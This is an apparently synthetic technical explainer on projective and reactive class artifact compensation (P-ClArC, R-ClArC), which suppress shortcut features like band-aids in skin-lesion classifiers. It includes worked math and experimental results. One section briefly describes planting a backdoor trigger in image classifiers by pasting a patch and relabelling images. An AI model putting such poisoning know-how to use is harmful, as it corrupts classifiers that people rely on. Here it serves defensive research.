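# Suppressing image artifacts at inference with projective and reactive class artifact compensation

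## Artifacts in image classifiers and the parts of the method

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) is a method for correcting image classifiers that rely on image features irrelevant to their task, such as a watermark or a ruler. It inserts one fixed calculation between two layers of the network without changing the trained weights. A later variant, reactive class artifact compensation (R-ClArC), applies the same calculation only to images that meet a stated condition. Both methods come from explainable AI, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

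A recurring example in this literature is a skin lesion classifier that counts a band-aid as evidence that the lesion is benign. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes a large archive of skin photographs, and many of the benign lesions in it have a colourful patch beside them. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, found patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones. (They take the patches for colour calibration charts, while most other authors call them band-aids, but the difference doesn't affect the method.) They trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, to separate benign from malignant lesions. When they painted over the patches in benign test images, the predictions changed enough to show that the network had partly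 relied on them. When they pasted patches into 361 malignant test images, misdiagnoses rose significantly. In a clinic, someone may photograph a lesion with a patch beside it before it is diagnosed, and if the lesion is malignant, the patch pushes the prediction towards benign.

Ordinary test scores are poor at revealing this fault, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same patches. Even comparing scores on images with and without patches can mislead. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) trained the same type of network on the same archive. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which scores how well the outputs rank malignant images above benign ones (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). The network scored 0.93 on the whole test set and 0.87 on the images without patches. A second network, which had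 seen no patches in training, showed nearly the same gap (0.93 against 0.88), so the benign lesions with patches are probably easier to classify for some other reason as well. Editing an image gives better evidence, because little apart from the patch changes.

### Artifacts, Clever Hans behaviour and backdoors

An artifact is an image feature that correlates with a class in the training data but should not determine the prediction. For skin images, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) lists artifacts including band-aids, rulers, ink markers, hair, dark corners and white reflections. It also lists skin redness, which is less obviously an artifact because a skin classifier may have to recognise vascular lesions. Identifying artifacts requires human judgement about the task, because statistics of the data cannot establish which features should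 determine the prediction.

A network shows Clever Hans behaviour when it makes correct predictions for the wrong reason, by relying on an artifact. The name comes from a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, until an investigation in 1907 found that it was reading its examiner's body language. An artifact in the data does not guarantee Clever Hans behaviour, so a user who finds one still has to check whether the network uses it. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested this on handwritten digits in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, the work that introduced P-ClArC. They trained ten networks, tinting 20% of the training images of a single digit for each, with a different colour for each network. All ten scored 98 to 99% on clean images. They then tinted every test image to make a poisoned test set, which is a test set with the artifact added on purpose. Accuracy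 fell below 30% for five of the networks, which had learned to associate the colour with the digit. The networks for the digits 2 and 4 had hardly learned the colour at all, although the artifact was just as frequent in their training data.

A backdoor is a trigger that an attacker plants in training images while changing their labels. The attacker might paste a small pattern into photographs of cats and ships and relabel them all "airplane". The pattern is then the only feature in those images that predicts the label, so the network learns to rely on it over everything else. A naturally occurring artifact appears alongside genuine features of the class in correctly labeled images, so its influence is weaker and it is harder to find.

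Anders and colleagues demonstrated the difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a patch of three by three pixels. To imitate a natural artifact, they added the patch to 25% of the airplanes. To create a backdoor, they added it to 10% of all images and relabelled these as airplanes. They then applied a known backdoor detector, which takes the activations of one class (defined below), finds the direction along which they vary most, and flags the images that lie far out along it. The detector separated the backdoored images perfectly, with an area under the curve of 1.0, but was barely better than chance for the natural artifact. Their networks reached less than 50% accuracy on clean images, so the experiment illustrates the difference but is weak evidence of its size in a competent classifier.

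The distinction also affects how to interpret the results of a correction. Removing a backdoor's influence should raise accuracy on the images that carry it, because the backdoor causes wrong answers. A natural artifact helps the network correctly classify images of the class it is associated with, so a successful correction may well lower accuracy on an ordinary test set.

### Activations, concept directions and heatmaps

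A neural network for images is a chain of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. P-ClArC requires the user to pick one hidden layer, which divides the network into two parts. The feature extractor is everything up to and including that layer, and it turns an image $x$ into a vector $a(x)$, called the activation. The head is everything after that layer, and it turns the activation into one score per class. The whole network is therefore $f(x) = \tilde{f}(a(x))$, where $\tilde{f}$ is the head. The split itself does not change the predictions, but it allows a correction to $a(x)$ before the head computes the scores.

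Correcting for a band-aid requires knowing how it changes the activation. The tool for this is the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in activation space that is meant to represent a concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; published at a conference in 2018) introduced it. The user collects images with and without the concept, passes both sets through the feature extractor, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing towards the images with the concept. Later papers also estimate the direction in other ways. The concept can be anything for which examples exist, and it can be chosen after the network is trained.

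Kim and colleagues used the vector to measure how sensitive a prediction is to a concept. If $v$ is the CAV, the sensitivity of a class score at the activation $a$ is

$$S = \nabla_a \tilde{f}(a) \cdot v,$$

that is, the rate at which the score changes when the activation moves a small step along $v$. A large positive value for the class "benign" and the concept "band-aid" means that a little more band-aid, as the network represents it, yields a higher score for "benign". P-ClArC takes over the vector and puts it to a different use, changing the activation along $v$ where Kim and colleagues only measured.

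The method assumes that the network represents the concept as roughly one direction, the same for all images. The linear classifier returns a vector even if this is false.

The CAV describes the artifact inside the network, whereas a heatmap shows where in the image the evidence for a prediction lies. The heatmaps in this literature mostly come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method of 2015. LRP starts from the score of a class and passes it backwards through the layers. Each neuron hands on its relevance to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

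$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to the input of neuron $j$. If a neuron holds a relevance of 6 and two neurons contributed 2 and 1 to its input, the first receives 4 and the second 2. No relevance gets lost on the way, so the values that arrive at the pixels add up to the class score. (In practice, researchers use different versions of the rule in different layers.) Pixels with positive relevance raised the score and pixels with negative relevance lowered it.

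Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a classifier of smiling and unsmiling faces. They added a watermark to every photograph and made it bolder in most of the smiling ones. In the heatmap of one unsmiling face, the mouth counts correctly towards "not smiling", while a bold watermark in the corner counts against it. Such heatmaps can reveal Clever Hans behaviour very quickly, but they are much weaker evidence of its absence, since the heatmap of an image without the artifact shows no sign of the problem even if the network relies on the artifact wherever it occurs.

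### Origin of the ClArC methods

Anders and colleagues, mostly at the Technische Universität Berlin and the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, posted the first version of their paper in December 2019. A later version introduced the name "class artifact compensation", and *Information Fusion* published the paper in 2022. The method first finds an artifact by clustering large numbers of heatmaps, then models the artifact (in most of the experiments as a concept activation vector, or CAV), and finally removes its influence.

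For the last stage, the paper proposed P-ClArC, which moves every activation to a fixed position along the artifact direction. Because the weights never adapt, the paper described this as suppressing the artifact rather than truly unlearning it, and the corrected network was not expected to generalise better. The paper claimed that P-ClArC requires little computation and gives a fairer estimate of how well a network performs without the artifact. Two related methods do involve further training. Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC), from the same paper, adds the artifact to training examples of all classes so that it no longer indicates one of them. Right reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), by Dreyer and colleagues, penalises the network for being sensitive to the artifact direction.

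Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues introduced the reactive variant, R-ClArC, in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024). They objected that P-ClArC alters every image, including the great majority that may contain no artifact. They give the example of a classifier that has learned to recognise horses by the hurdles in the background. Hurdles are striped, and if the network represents hurdles and stripes by similar directions, suppressing hurdles also weakens stripes, which the network needs to tell zebras from horses. R-ClArC therefore first decides for each image which artifacts, if any, to suppress. Bareeva and colleagues present this as a general principle that could apply to other corrections of trained networks, though they tested it only with P-ClArC.

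Much of this work comes from a small group of connected researchers. Wojciech Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin co-wrote both the 2020 and the 2024 papers. Delzer and Bender reimplemented P-ClArC and RR-ClArC and compared them with methods from other research communities, but left out R-ClArC as too recent. They belong to the same machine learning group in Berlin as two of the original paper's authors.

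### ISIC2019 and FunnyBirds

Most of the evidence on R-ClArC comes from two datasets. One is ISIC2019, the training set of a challenge that the International Skin Imaging Collaboration held in 2019. It contains 25,331 close-up images of skin lesions, drawn from several older collections with different image sizes (Steppan, 2021, *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning*). There are eight classes: melanoma, melanocytic nevus (a common mole), basal cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, benign keratosis, dermatofibroma, vascular lesion and squamous cell carcinoma. Some authors, including Anders and colleagues, count nine. The challenge also allowed the answer "unknown" (*Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, 2021), but the training set has no such class. The labels of the 8,238 official test images are not public, so researchers hold back part of the training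 set for testing.

In ISIC2019, band-aids occur only among the melanocytic nevi, the largest class and a benign one. Bareeva and colleagues also worked with pen markings on the skin, which are associated with nevi and benign keratoses, and bright reflections, which are associated with benign keratoses. The main attraction of the dataset is that all three artifacts got into it by accident, but this also means there is no record of which pixels belong to an artifact. Bareeva and colleagues had to derive the outlines from LRP heatmaps and discard by hand those that looked wrong, so any measurement that depends on the outlines is approximate.

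FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, is a program that renders cartoonish birds in three-dimensional scenes. Each bird has five parts, such as a beak and eyes, with several options for each part. The experimenter controls these parts as well as the background objects, lighting and camera. The experimenter can also render the same scene with and without an artifact, and the program provides the artifact's exact outline.

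Bareeva and colleagues built two datasets with FunnyBirds. The first has two classes of 5,000 birds each and contains a backdoor: they put a green box into 33% of the training images of one class and relabeled those images as the other class. The second has ten classes of 1,000 birds each and imitates natural artifacts. Half of the birds in one class have between one and ten particular objects in the background, always at the same place relative to the bird. To encourage a network to learn these objects, they made this class and three others differ only in the beak. They also gave images with and without the artifacts the same number of background objects overall, because a network might otherwise have learned to count them. These design choices make results on FunnyBirds easy to interpret, but the synthetic images differ greatly from dermatologists' photographs, and a method that works on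 one may fail on the other.

### What a user must have

A user of P-ClArC must be able to read a hidden layer's activations and pass altered ones to the head. Having the network's weights makes this possible, but a user cannot apply the method to a hosted classifier that only accepts images and returns labels.

The user also needs images labelled as with or without the artifact, since these determine both the direction and the position to which the activations move. This tends to be the harder requirement. Many papers assume that such labels exist, but Delzer and Bender object that in practice they rarely do, so the user has to label images by hand or cluster heatmaps. Somebody must also have noticed the artifact first, so users can't deliberately suppress an unidentified artifact with P-ClArC.

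In return, the user needs neither the full training set nor any retraining of the network. R-ClArC also needs a rule for when to suppress the artifact. The simplest rule is based on the predicted class, so the user only has to know which classes the artifact is associated with. A rule based on whether the artifact is present needs a detector, which the user can train on the same kind of labelled images.

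## How the projection changes an activation and a prediction

P-ClArC calculates its correction from two vectors: the artifact direction $v$, scaled to a length of 1, and the mean activation $z$ of images without the artifact. It replaces the activation $a$ of an image with

$$h(a) = a - v\,v^\top (a - z).$$

The inner product $v^\top(a - z)$ measures how much further the image lies along the artifact direction $v$ than the average clean image. The formula multiplies $v$ by this number and subtracts the result from $a$ to remove the excess. If the image lies less far along $v$ than the average, the number is negative and the correction moves the image forwards. Afterwards, every image has the same position along $v$, $v^\top z$, and keeps its old position in all perpendicular directions.

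The formula depends on $z$ only through the reference value $v^\top z$, so replacing $z$ with any other point that has the same inner product with $v$ gives identical results. Reversing $v$ also makes no difference, because $v$ occurs twice in the formula. However, $v$ must have unit length, and a linear classifier usually returns a weight vector of some other length. If $v$ were twice as long as it should be, the formula would subtract four times the excess.

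Other papers express the same calculation differently. Anders and colleagues write it as $(I - vv^\top)a + vv^\top z$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, add a multiple of the direction to the activation, and choose the multiple for each image so that the result matches the clean average along $v$. The version with the identity matrix is convenient for algebra but inefficient to compute as written. In VGG16, the activation after the last convolutional layer has 100,352 numbers for an image of standard size, so $I - vv^\top$ would have about ten billion entries. The formula at the top needs only one inner product and one subtraction.

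### The smallest change that reaches the reference value

Many other changes would also bring an image to the reference value. Bareeva and colleagues derive P-ClArC as the smallest of them, measured by ordinary distance in activation space. For a single artifact, the problem is to find the point $p$ that solves

$$\min_p \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top (p - z) = 0.$$

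The standard technique adds the constraint to the objective with an unknown multiplier $\lambda$, which gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert p - a \rVert^2 + \lambda v^\top(p - z)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $p = a - \lambda v$, so the best change to $a$ is a multiple of $v$. Substituting this into the constraint and using $v^\top v = 1$ gives $v^\top a - \lambda - v^\top z = 0$, so $\lambda = v^\top(a - z)$. With this $\lambda$, $p = h(a)$.

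The points that satisfy the constraint form a flat surface perpendicular to $v$, so the shortest path from an activation to that surface is parallel to $v$. However, the shortest move in activation space does not necessarily change the prediction least, because the head may be very sensitive to short moves in some directions and barely affected by long moves in others.

### A worked example

Suppose the chosen layer has only two neurons and the artifact is a band-aid. Let the artifact direction be $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and the mean clean activation be $z = (2, 1)$. A photograph of a malignant lesion with a band-aid has the activation $a = (3, 4)$.

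Its position along the artifact direction is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$. The reference value is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the excess is 3. Subtracting $3v = (1.8, 2.4)$ from the activation leaves

$$h(a) = (3, 4) - (1.8, 2.4) = (1.2, 1.6),$$

whose position along $v$ is $0.72 + 1.28 = 2$, as intended.

In this example, the head computes one score with the weights $w = (0.5, 1)$ and the constant $b = -3$, and a positive score means "benign". Before the correction, the score is $1.5 + 4 - 3 = 2.5$, and the network wrongly classifies the lesion as benign. After the correction, the score is $0.6 + 1.6 - 3 = -0.8$, and the prediction changes to malignant. If the network converts scores to probabilities with a sigmoid function, the probability of "benign" falls from 92% to 31%.

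The drop of 3.3 is the product of two numbers. One is the excess of 3. The other is $w^\top v = 0.5 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 1.1$, which is the sensitivity that Kim and colleagues defined, since the gradient of a linear score is just its weight vector. For a linear head, the correction always changes the score by

$$-(w^\top v)\; v^\top (a - z).$$

The projection has no effect on the prediction if the head's output does not depend on the artifact direction, and its effect grows in proportion to that dependence.

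### Why the reference value is not zero

A simpler correction would remove the component along $v$, using $a - vv^\top a$. This would also stop the head from using the artifact direction, but clean images usually have a nonzero component along $v$. In the example, the average clean image has a component of 2, and the head has learned to work with images near that value. Removing the component moves the average clean image from $(2, 1)$ to $(0.8, -0.6)$ and lowers its score from $-1$ to $-3.2$, although the image contains no artifact.

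Zero would be the right value in the idealised model that Anders and colleagues start from, where each data point is a sum of fixed patterns, one for each concept present. If all the other patterns are perpendicular to the artifact direction, a clean point has no component along it. Real activations rarely have this property. For example, many layers output only non-negative numbers, so their averages are positive and $v^\top z$ is generally not zero.

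Someone who implements the method from the paper by Anders and colleagues needs to watch a sign. Their equation 27 adds the reference term $vv^\top z$, but section 3.2 prints the formula again with a minus in front of it. The minus must be a misprint, because it would move every image to $-v^\top z$, on the opposite side of zero, and even average clean images would change a great deal. The scores for the example show the size of the error:

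| Correction | Image with band-aid, $(3, 4)$ | Average clean image, $(2, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| P-ClArC | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Component set to zero | −3.0 | −3.2 |
| Formula with the minus sign | −5.2 | −5.4 |

Equation 10 in the paper also mistakenly assigns the label 0 to images that contain the artifact, although the formulas after it use 0 for clean images. Swapping the labels would reverse $v$, which is harmless, but it would also make $z$ the mean of the images with the artifact. The projection would then give every image the artifact instead of removing it. A-ClArC does this on purpose, and Delzer and Bender point out that it differs mathematically from P-ClArC only in the choice of $z$. A-ClArC has to retrain the head afterwards because the original head would assign most of the altered images to the artifact's class.

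### Folding the correction into the head

The head in the example is a single linear layer, which means that it computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. A user can build the correction into such a layer. Inserting $h(a)$ into the score gives

$$w^\top h(a) + b = \underbrace{w^\top (I - vv^\top)}_{w'^\top} a + \underbrace{b + (w^\top v)(v^\top z)}_{b'},$$

so the corrected network is an ordinary linear layer with the weights $w' = (I - vv^\top)w$ and the constant $b'$. In the example,

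$$w' = (0.5, 1) - 1.1 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.16, 0.12), \qquad b' = -3 + 1.1 \times 2 = -0.8.$$

For the uncorrected activation $(3, 4)$, the new layer gives $-0.48 + 0.48 - 0.8 = -0.8$, the same score as before. The new weights are perpendicular to $v$, so the score no longer depends on the activation's position along $v$. The corrected network runs as fast as the original. Its weights have changed, but no training has taken place.

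Folding works because a weighted sum can be computed separately for the activation and the subtracted correction. This fails if a nonlinear operation comes between the projection and the linear layer. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an image has the activation $(0, 5)$. Its position along $v$ is 4, so the projection subtracts $2v$ and produces $(-1.2, 3.4)$. A ReLU turns this into $(0, 3.4)$, and the original weights then give a score of 0.4. In the folded version, the ReLU leaves $(0, 5)$ unchanged and the folded layer gives a score of $-0.2$, so the two versions of the network make different predictions about the lesion.

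Convolutional layers are also linear, but they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. If the artifact direction differs between positions, the projection can't be merged into these shared weights, so the user keeps it as a separate step. R-ClArC has to skip the correction for some images, so it also needs a separate step unless the user stores both versions of the head.

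A network built from linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning it is linear within each of many regions. Anders and colleagues argue that the logistic regression result therefore carries over directly to neural networks. But the projection can move an activation into another region, where the head has different weights. The projection can still always be inserted as a separate layer, but the folding formula and the simple product of sensitivity and excess are only reliable within one region. For a head with several layers, we can find the correction's effect on a prediction by running the head on the corrected activation.

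### What the method assumes about the activations

P-ClArC assumes that the artifact raises the activation along $v$ when it appears in an image, and that clean images barely vary along $v$. Anders and colleagues derive the low variation from what they call a strong assumption, that the network encodes every other concept in directions perpendicular to $v$. If this holds, all clean images already lie near the reference value, so the projection leaves them almost unchanged.

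If the artifact moves activations in some direction other than $v$, the projection removes only part of its influence. Suppose that adding a band-aid shifts the activation by $(0, 2.5)$, while the estimated direction is still $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The projection removes $(1.2, 1.6)$ from the shift and leaves $(-1.2, 0.9)$, whose length is 1.5. Even with a cosine similarity of 0.8, 60% of the shift's length remains. With a similarity of 0.5, 87% would remain.

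The remainder's effect on the prediction depends on the head. In the example, the band-aid originally adds 2.5 to the "benign" score, and the remainder adds only 0.3 because this head reacts weakly to it. Another head could react strongly. If $v$ is a poor direction, it partly describes features other than the band-aid, so the correction can also remove $(1.2, 1.6)$ worth of something useful.

If clean images vary along $v$, the projection alters images that need no correction. Suppose a clean photograph of a benign lesion has the activation $(2.6, 1.8)$, which is $z + v$, and one of a malignant lesion has $(1.4, 0.2)$, which is $z - v$. The original head scores them 0.1 and $-2.1$ and classifies both correctly. The projection moves both to $(2, 1)$, which scores $-1$, so the benign lesion is misclassified as malignant. Adjusting the head cannot fix this, because the two images now have identical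 activations.

For a linear head, the scores of clean images change by the sensitivity $w^\top v$ times their distance from the reference value. These changes average to zero over the images used to compute $z$, so the mean score can look unchanged even when many individual predictions flip. A large $w^\top v$ is the reason for correcting the network, but it also proportionally increases the damage to clean images that vary along $v$. Clean images varied considerably along $v$ in the networks that Bareeva and colleagues measured.

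Even a perfectly estimated direction leaves one difficulty. The projection treats all classes alike, although a feature can be an artifact for one class and a legitimate sign of another. In a network with several classes, each class has its own weight vector, and all of them lose access to the position along $v$. Delzer and Bender warn that this may lower overall accuracy, and Dreyer and colleagues name it as one of the two main weaknesses of methods that alter activations. (The other is that retraining on altered activations, as in A-ClArC, may unlearn the artifact only in part.)

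### Which images should set the reference value

Raising the reference value by $\delta$ adds the same constant, $(w^\top v)\,\delta$, to a linear head's score for every image, so the decision boundary moves parallel to itself.

Anders and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, on points in a plane. Classes A and B differ in vertical position, so a classifier trained on clean data learns a horizontal boundary halfway between them. The experimenters then give some points in class A an artifact that shifts them far to the right. A classifier trained on these points learns a tilted boundary, because being further right is now evidence for class A.

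P-ClArC makes the boundary horizontal again, since the corrected weights ignore the horizontal position. The boundary's height depends on $z$. If $z$ is the mean of the clean points of class A, the boundary lies at the height where the tilted line passed between the clean points of the two classes. These points keep their old scores, but the boundary ends up somewhat closer to class A than to class B. The paper mentions an alternative, the mean of all points in class A, with and without the artifact. This moves the reference value to the right, where the tilted line runs closer to class B, so the corrected boundary moves back towards the middle, but clean points no longer keep their scores.

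Delzer and Bender use a similar sketch to explain why P-ClArC can work without further training. If the artifact occurs in only one class, the network has learned to separate the classes on clean images, and the projection makes every image resemble a clean one. The logistic regression example supports this, but it also shows that the boundary learned for clean images may be slightly misplaced. If the artifact occurs in several classes, the learned boundary can have a different shape, and Delzer and Bender say the head may then need some training.

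The user also chooses whether to average over the clean images of one class or of all classes. This makes no difference in the logistic regression example, because the clean points of both classes have about the same horizontal position. It matters when the classes lie at different positions along $v$. In the band-aid example, suppose $z$ is the mean over both classes, which is 2 along $v$, and the clean benign lesions alone average 3. If the user computes $z$ from the benign lesions only, $b'$ rises from $-0.8$ to $0.3$. The photograph at $(3, 4)$ then scores 0.3, so the network classifies the malignant lesion as benign again, even though the band-aid no longer affects the score. The network also misses the clean malignant lesion at $(1.4, 0.2)$, which now scores 0.1.

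A reference value from one class thus leaves that class's clean images almost unchanged, but moves all other images to that class's typical position. If this position is evidence for the class, every image receives some of that evidence. An average over all classes doesn't deliberately favour any one of them, but it is still weighted towards the largest, which in ISIC2019 is also the class with the band-aids. Anders and colleagues use the clean images of a single class, as do Delzer and Bender. Bareeva and colleagues define $z$ as the mean over the clean examples for the artifact, which they drew mostly from the class or classes associated with it.

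A watermark can be absent, but some features have no clean state. For confounding features such as gender and colour casts, Delzer and Bender had to declare one of the two values clean. If the feature is gender, the reference value makes every face resemble either an average man or an average woman along $v$. The distinction between P-ClArC and A-ClArC is less clear in such cases.

### Several artifacts at once

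A network may rely on more than one artifact. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the artifact directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$, and let $z$ be the mean activation of images that contain none of these artifacts. Bareeva and colleagues extend the constraint so that the corrected activation has to match $z$ along every direction, $V^\top(p - z) = 0$. The smallest change that achieves this is

$$h(a) = a - V (V^\top V)^{-1} V^\top (a - z).$$

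The derivation is the same as before, except that each artifact has its own multiplier. The last line of the published derivation has the image $x$ where the activation should be. The vector $V^\top(a - z)$ lists the image's excess along each direction. The matrix $V^\top V$ contains the inner products between the directions, and its inverse corrects for their overlap, so the method does not subtract a shared component twice. The inverse also corrects for length, so the columns of $V$ need not have length 1. With a single direction of length 1, $V^\top V$ equals 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. R-ClArC uses the same formula, but only with the directions its condition selects for the image.

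Applying the single projection once for each artifact gives the right result only if the directions are perpendicular. We can see why by extending the example to three neurons, with $v_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, $v_2 = (1, 0, 0)$, $z = (2, 1, 5)$ and $a = (3, 4, 7)$. The joint formula gives $(2, 1, 7)$, which matches $z$ along both directions and keeps the third coordinate of $a$, which neither artifact affects.

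Projecting along $v_1$ alone gives $(1.2, 1.6, 7)$, which has the correct position of 2 along $v_1$. Projecting this along $v_2$ sets the first coordinate to 2 and gives $(2, 1.6, 7)$. But moving along $v_2$ also changes the position along $v_1$, which is now 2.48, so some of the first artifact has returned. Projecting in the opposite order gives $(0.56, 2.08, 7)$, which is correct along $v_1$ and wrong along $v_2$. The result therefore depends on an arbitrary order, and only the last artifact projected is fully suppressed. Repeating the cycle would converge on $(2, 1, 7)$, since each further projection here reduces the remaining error to 60% of its previous size, but the joint formula reaches this point in one step.

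Separate projections have another drawback if each uses its own reference value. Images without band-aids may still contain rulers, so their mean can include the influence of rulers. Averaging only images without any of the artifacts avoids this, but it requires labels for all the artifacts on the same images, and few images may qualify when there are many artifacts.

The directions must also be linearly independent, because $V^\top V$ has no inverse if one direction is a linear combination of the others. Two nearly identical directions are allowed but risky, because the joint projection removes everything in the plane they span, and the orientation of that plane depends on the small difference between them, which may be mostly noise.

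Each additional direction also removes another dimension from the activations. Bareeva and colleagues show this danger with artificial three-dimensional data. The clean points of class 1 centre on $(0, 8, 0)$ and those of class 2 on $(6, 1, 1)$. Class 1 also includes points with one artifact, around $(1, 8, 8)$, and points with another, around $(1, 1, 8)$. They trained a small network on these points and applied P-ClArC directly to the inputs. Many class 2 points crossed the decision boundary, although none of them contained an artifact.

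A calculation with the centres shows how this can happen. Suppose that $z$ is the clean centre of class 1 and that the two directions, $(1, 0, 8)$ and $(1, -7, 8)$, run from it to the centres of the artifact groups. The projection then leaves only one dimension untouched. It moves the centre of class 2 from $(6, 1, 1)$ to about $(5.8, 8, -0.7)$, giving it the same second coordinate as the centre of class 1. The original network could use this coordinate to tell the classes apart, but the second artifact changes it too, and the projection cannot remove the artifact's effect without also removing the difference between the classes in this coordinate. The distance between the two class centres shrinks from 9.3 to 5.8.

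## Choosing the example images and the layer

P-ClArC takes the artifact direction $v$ and the clean mean $z$ from example images, so it suppresses whatever distinguishes the images labelled as having the artifact from those labelled as clean, including differences the user did not intend. The layer matters too, because an artifact may have a distinct direction in one layer and overlap with useful features in another.

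### Labelling by hand or by clustering heatmaps

The simplest way to label images is to look at them. P-ClArC only needs labels for a representative sample. Anders and colleagues picked both sets by hand to correct a classifier that had learned to associate shirt collars with men. But if an artifact occurs in 1% of images, a user has to look through about 10,000 to find 100 examples.

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces this work by clustering heatmaps. The user computes a heatmap $h_i$ for every image of a class and measures how similar the heatmaps are, for example with

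$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. SpRAy keeps only the similarities between near neighbours, collects them in a matrix $S$, and computes $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a short list of coordinates, and closely linked heatmaps get similar coordinates. The user plots these, looks at a few images from each cluster, and labels whole clusters at once.

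The clusters reflect how the network used each image, which may differ from what the image contains. If the network ignored the band-aid in a photograph, the heatmap for that photograph may be grouped with those of clean images.

Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to datasets with many classes by scoring how cleanly the heatmaps of each class separate into clusters, so that a user can inspect the most suspicious classes first. They checked the score by hand on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Among the 20 classes with the highest scores, the ranking agreed well with their judgement of which classes contained artifacts. Agreement was close to chance among 63 random classes and the 20 lowest, and a very low score did not guarantee that a class was free of artifacts. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of 32 clusters contained good examples of trunks, and only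 the third contained an artifact, bare male upper bodies. On the tinted digits, SpRAy did not reveal a problem for the digit 8, although the network often mistook other digits for an 8 when they had its colour.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy under much harder conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 images in two classes, A and B, with as few as ten images in the rarest combinations of class and artifact. In the "symmetric" versions, 98% of class B and 2% of class A had the artifact. In the "asymmetric" versions, 2% of class B and half of class A did. The table gives the percentage of SpRAy's labels that were correct in each group, in the order A without the artifact, A with it, B without it, B with it.

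| Dataset | Artifact | True group sizes | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Background brightness | 490 / 10 / 10 / 490 | 100 / 100 / 81.8 / 99.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Background brightness | 250 / 250 / 490 / 10 | 99.2 / 98.4 / 99.8 / 100 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 490 / 10 / 10 / 490 | 99.1 / 20.0 / 58.3 / 99.4 |
| Breast cancer tissue, asymmetric | Colour cast of a hospital's images | 250 / 250 / 490 / 10 | 71.3 / 64.5 / 99.8 / 81.8 |
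| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 401 / 125 / 114 / 660 | 87.3 / 76.1 / 63.4 / 96.5 |

The 20% for unsmiling faces means that only six of the 30 images that SpRAy assigned to the bold watermark group belonged there. A direction estimated from these 30 images would mostly describe something other than the watermark. SpRAy produced no usable labels for the asymmetric version of the smiling faces or for either version of a hair colour dataset in which the artifact was gender. The hair colour images often clustered by background colour instead. In the symmetric tissue dataset, a black bar in a few images interfered with SpRAy's detection of the colour cast, and SpRAy produced labels for only one of the two classes.

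Small groups explain only part of this, and the subtlety of the artifact evidently matters too. In the asymmetric tissue dataset, half of class A came from each hospital, yet only about two thirds of its labels were correct, compared with half for guessing.

Even the good results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering algorithms almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on plots of the coordinates, after trying many settings. They knew which artifact they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same clusters. (With SpRAy labels in place of the true ones, P-ClArC did worse on four of the five datasets in the table.)

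Pahde and colleagues (2023) describe a broader procedure in *Reveal to Revise*. The user looks for artifacts by inspecting outlying heatmaps or the concepts that hidden neurons represent, then labels the affected images and locates the artifact in them. After correcting the network, the user evaluates it again and can repeat the cycle for any remaining artifacts. Bareeva and colleagues used this procedure to identify band-aids, skin markers and reflections in ISIC2019.

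### Why both sets should come from the same class

Suppose that an image's activation is the average for its class, $\mu_A$ or $\mu_B$, plus a shift $d$ if the artifact is present. Let class A make up a share $\rho$ of the images with the artifact and a share $\pi$ of the images without it. The difference between the mean activations of the two sets is then

$$d + (\rho - \pi)(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

The second term is unrelated to the artifact. In ISIC2019, all band-aids appear in images of melanocytic nevi, so $\rho = 1$ if class A is nevi. If only half of the clean examples are nevi, the estimated direction contains half of the difference between nevi and other lesions, and projecting along it makes the classes harder to tell apart. If all the clean examples are nevi too, $\pi = 1$ and the term disappears. Delzer and Bender therefore take both sets from one class, provided that each set is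 representative of that class. If an artifact occurs in several classes, the formula suggests that giving both sets the same mix of classes would also remove the term.

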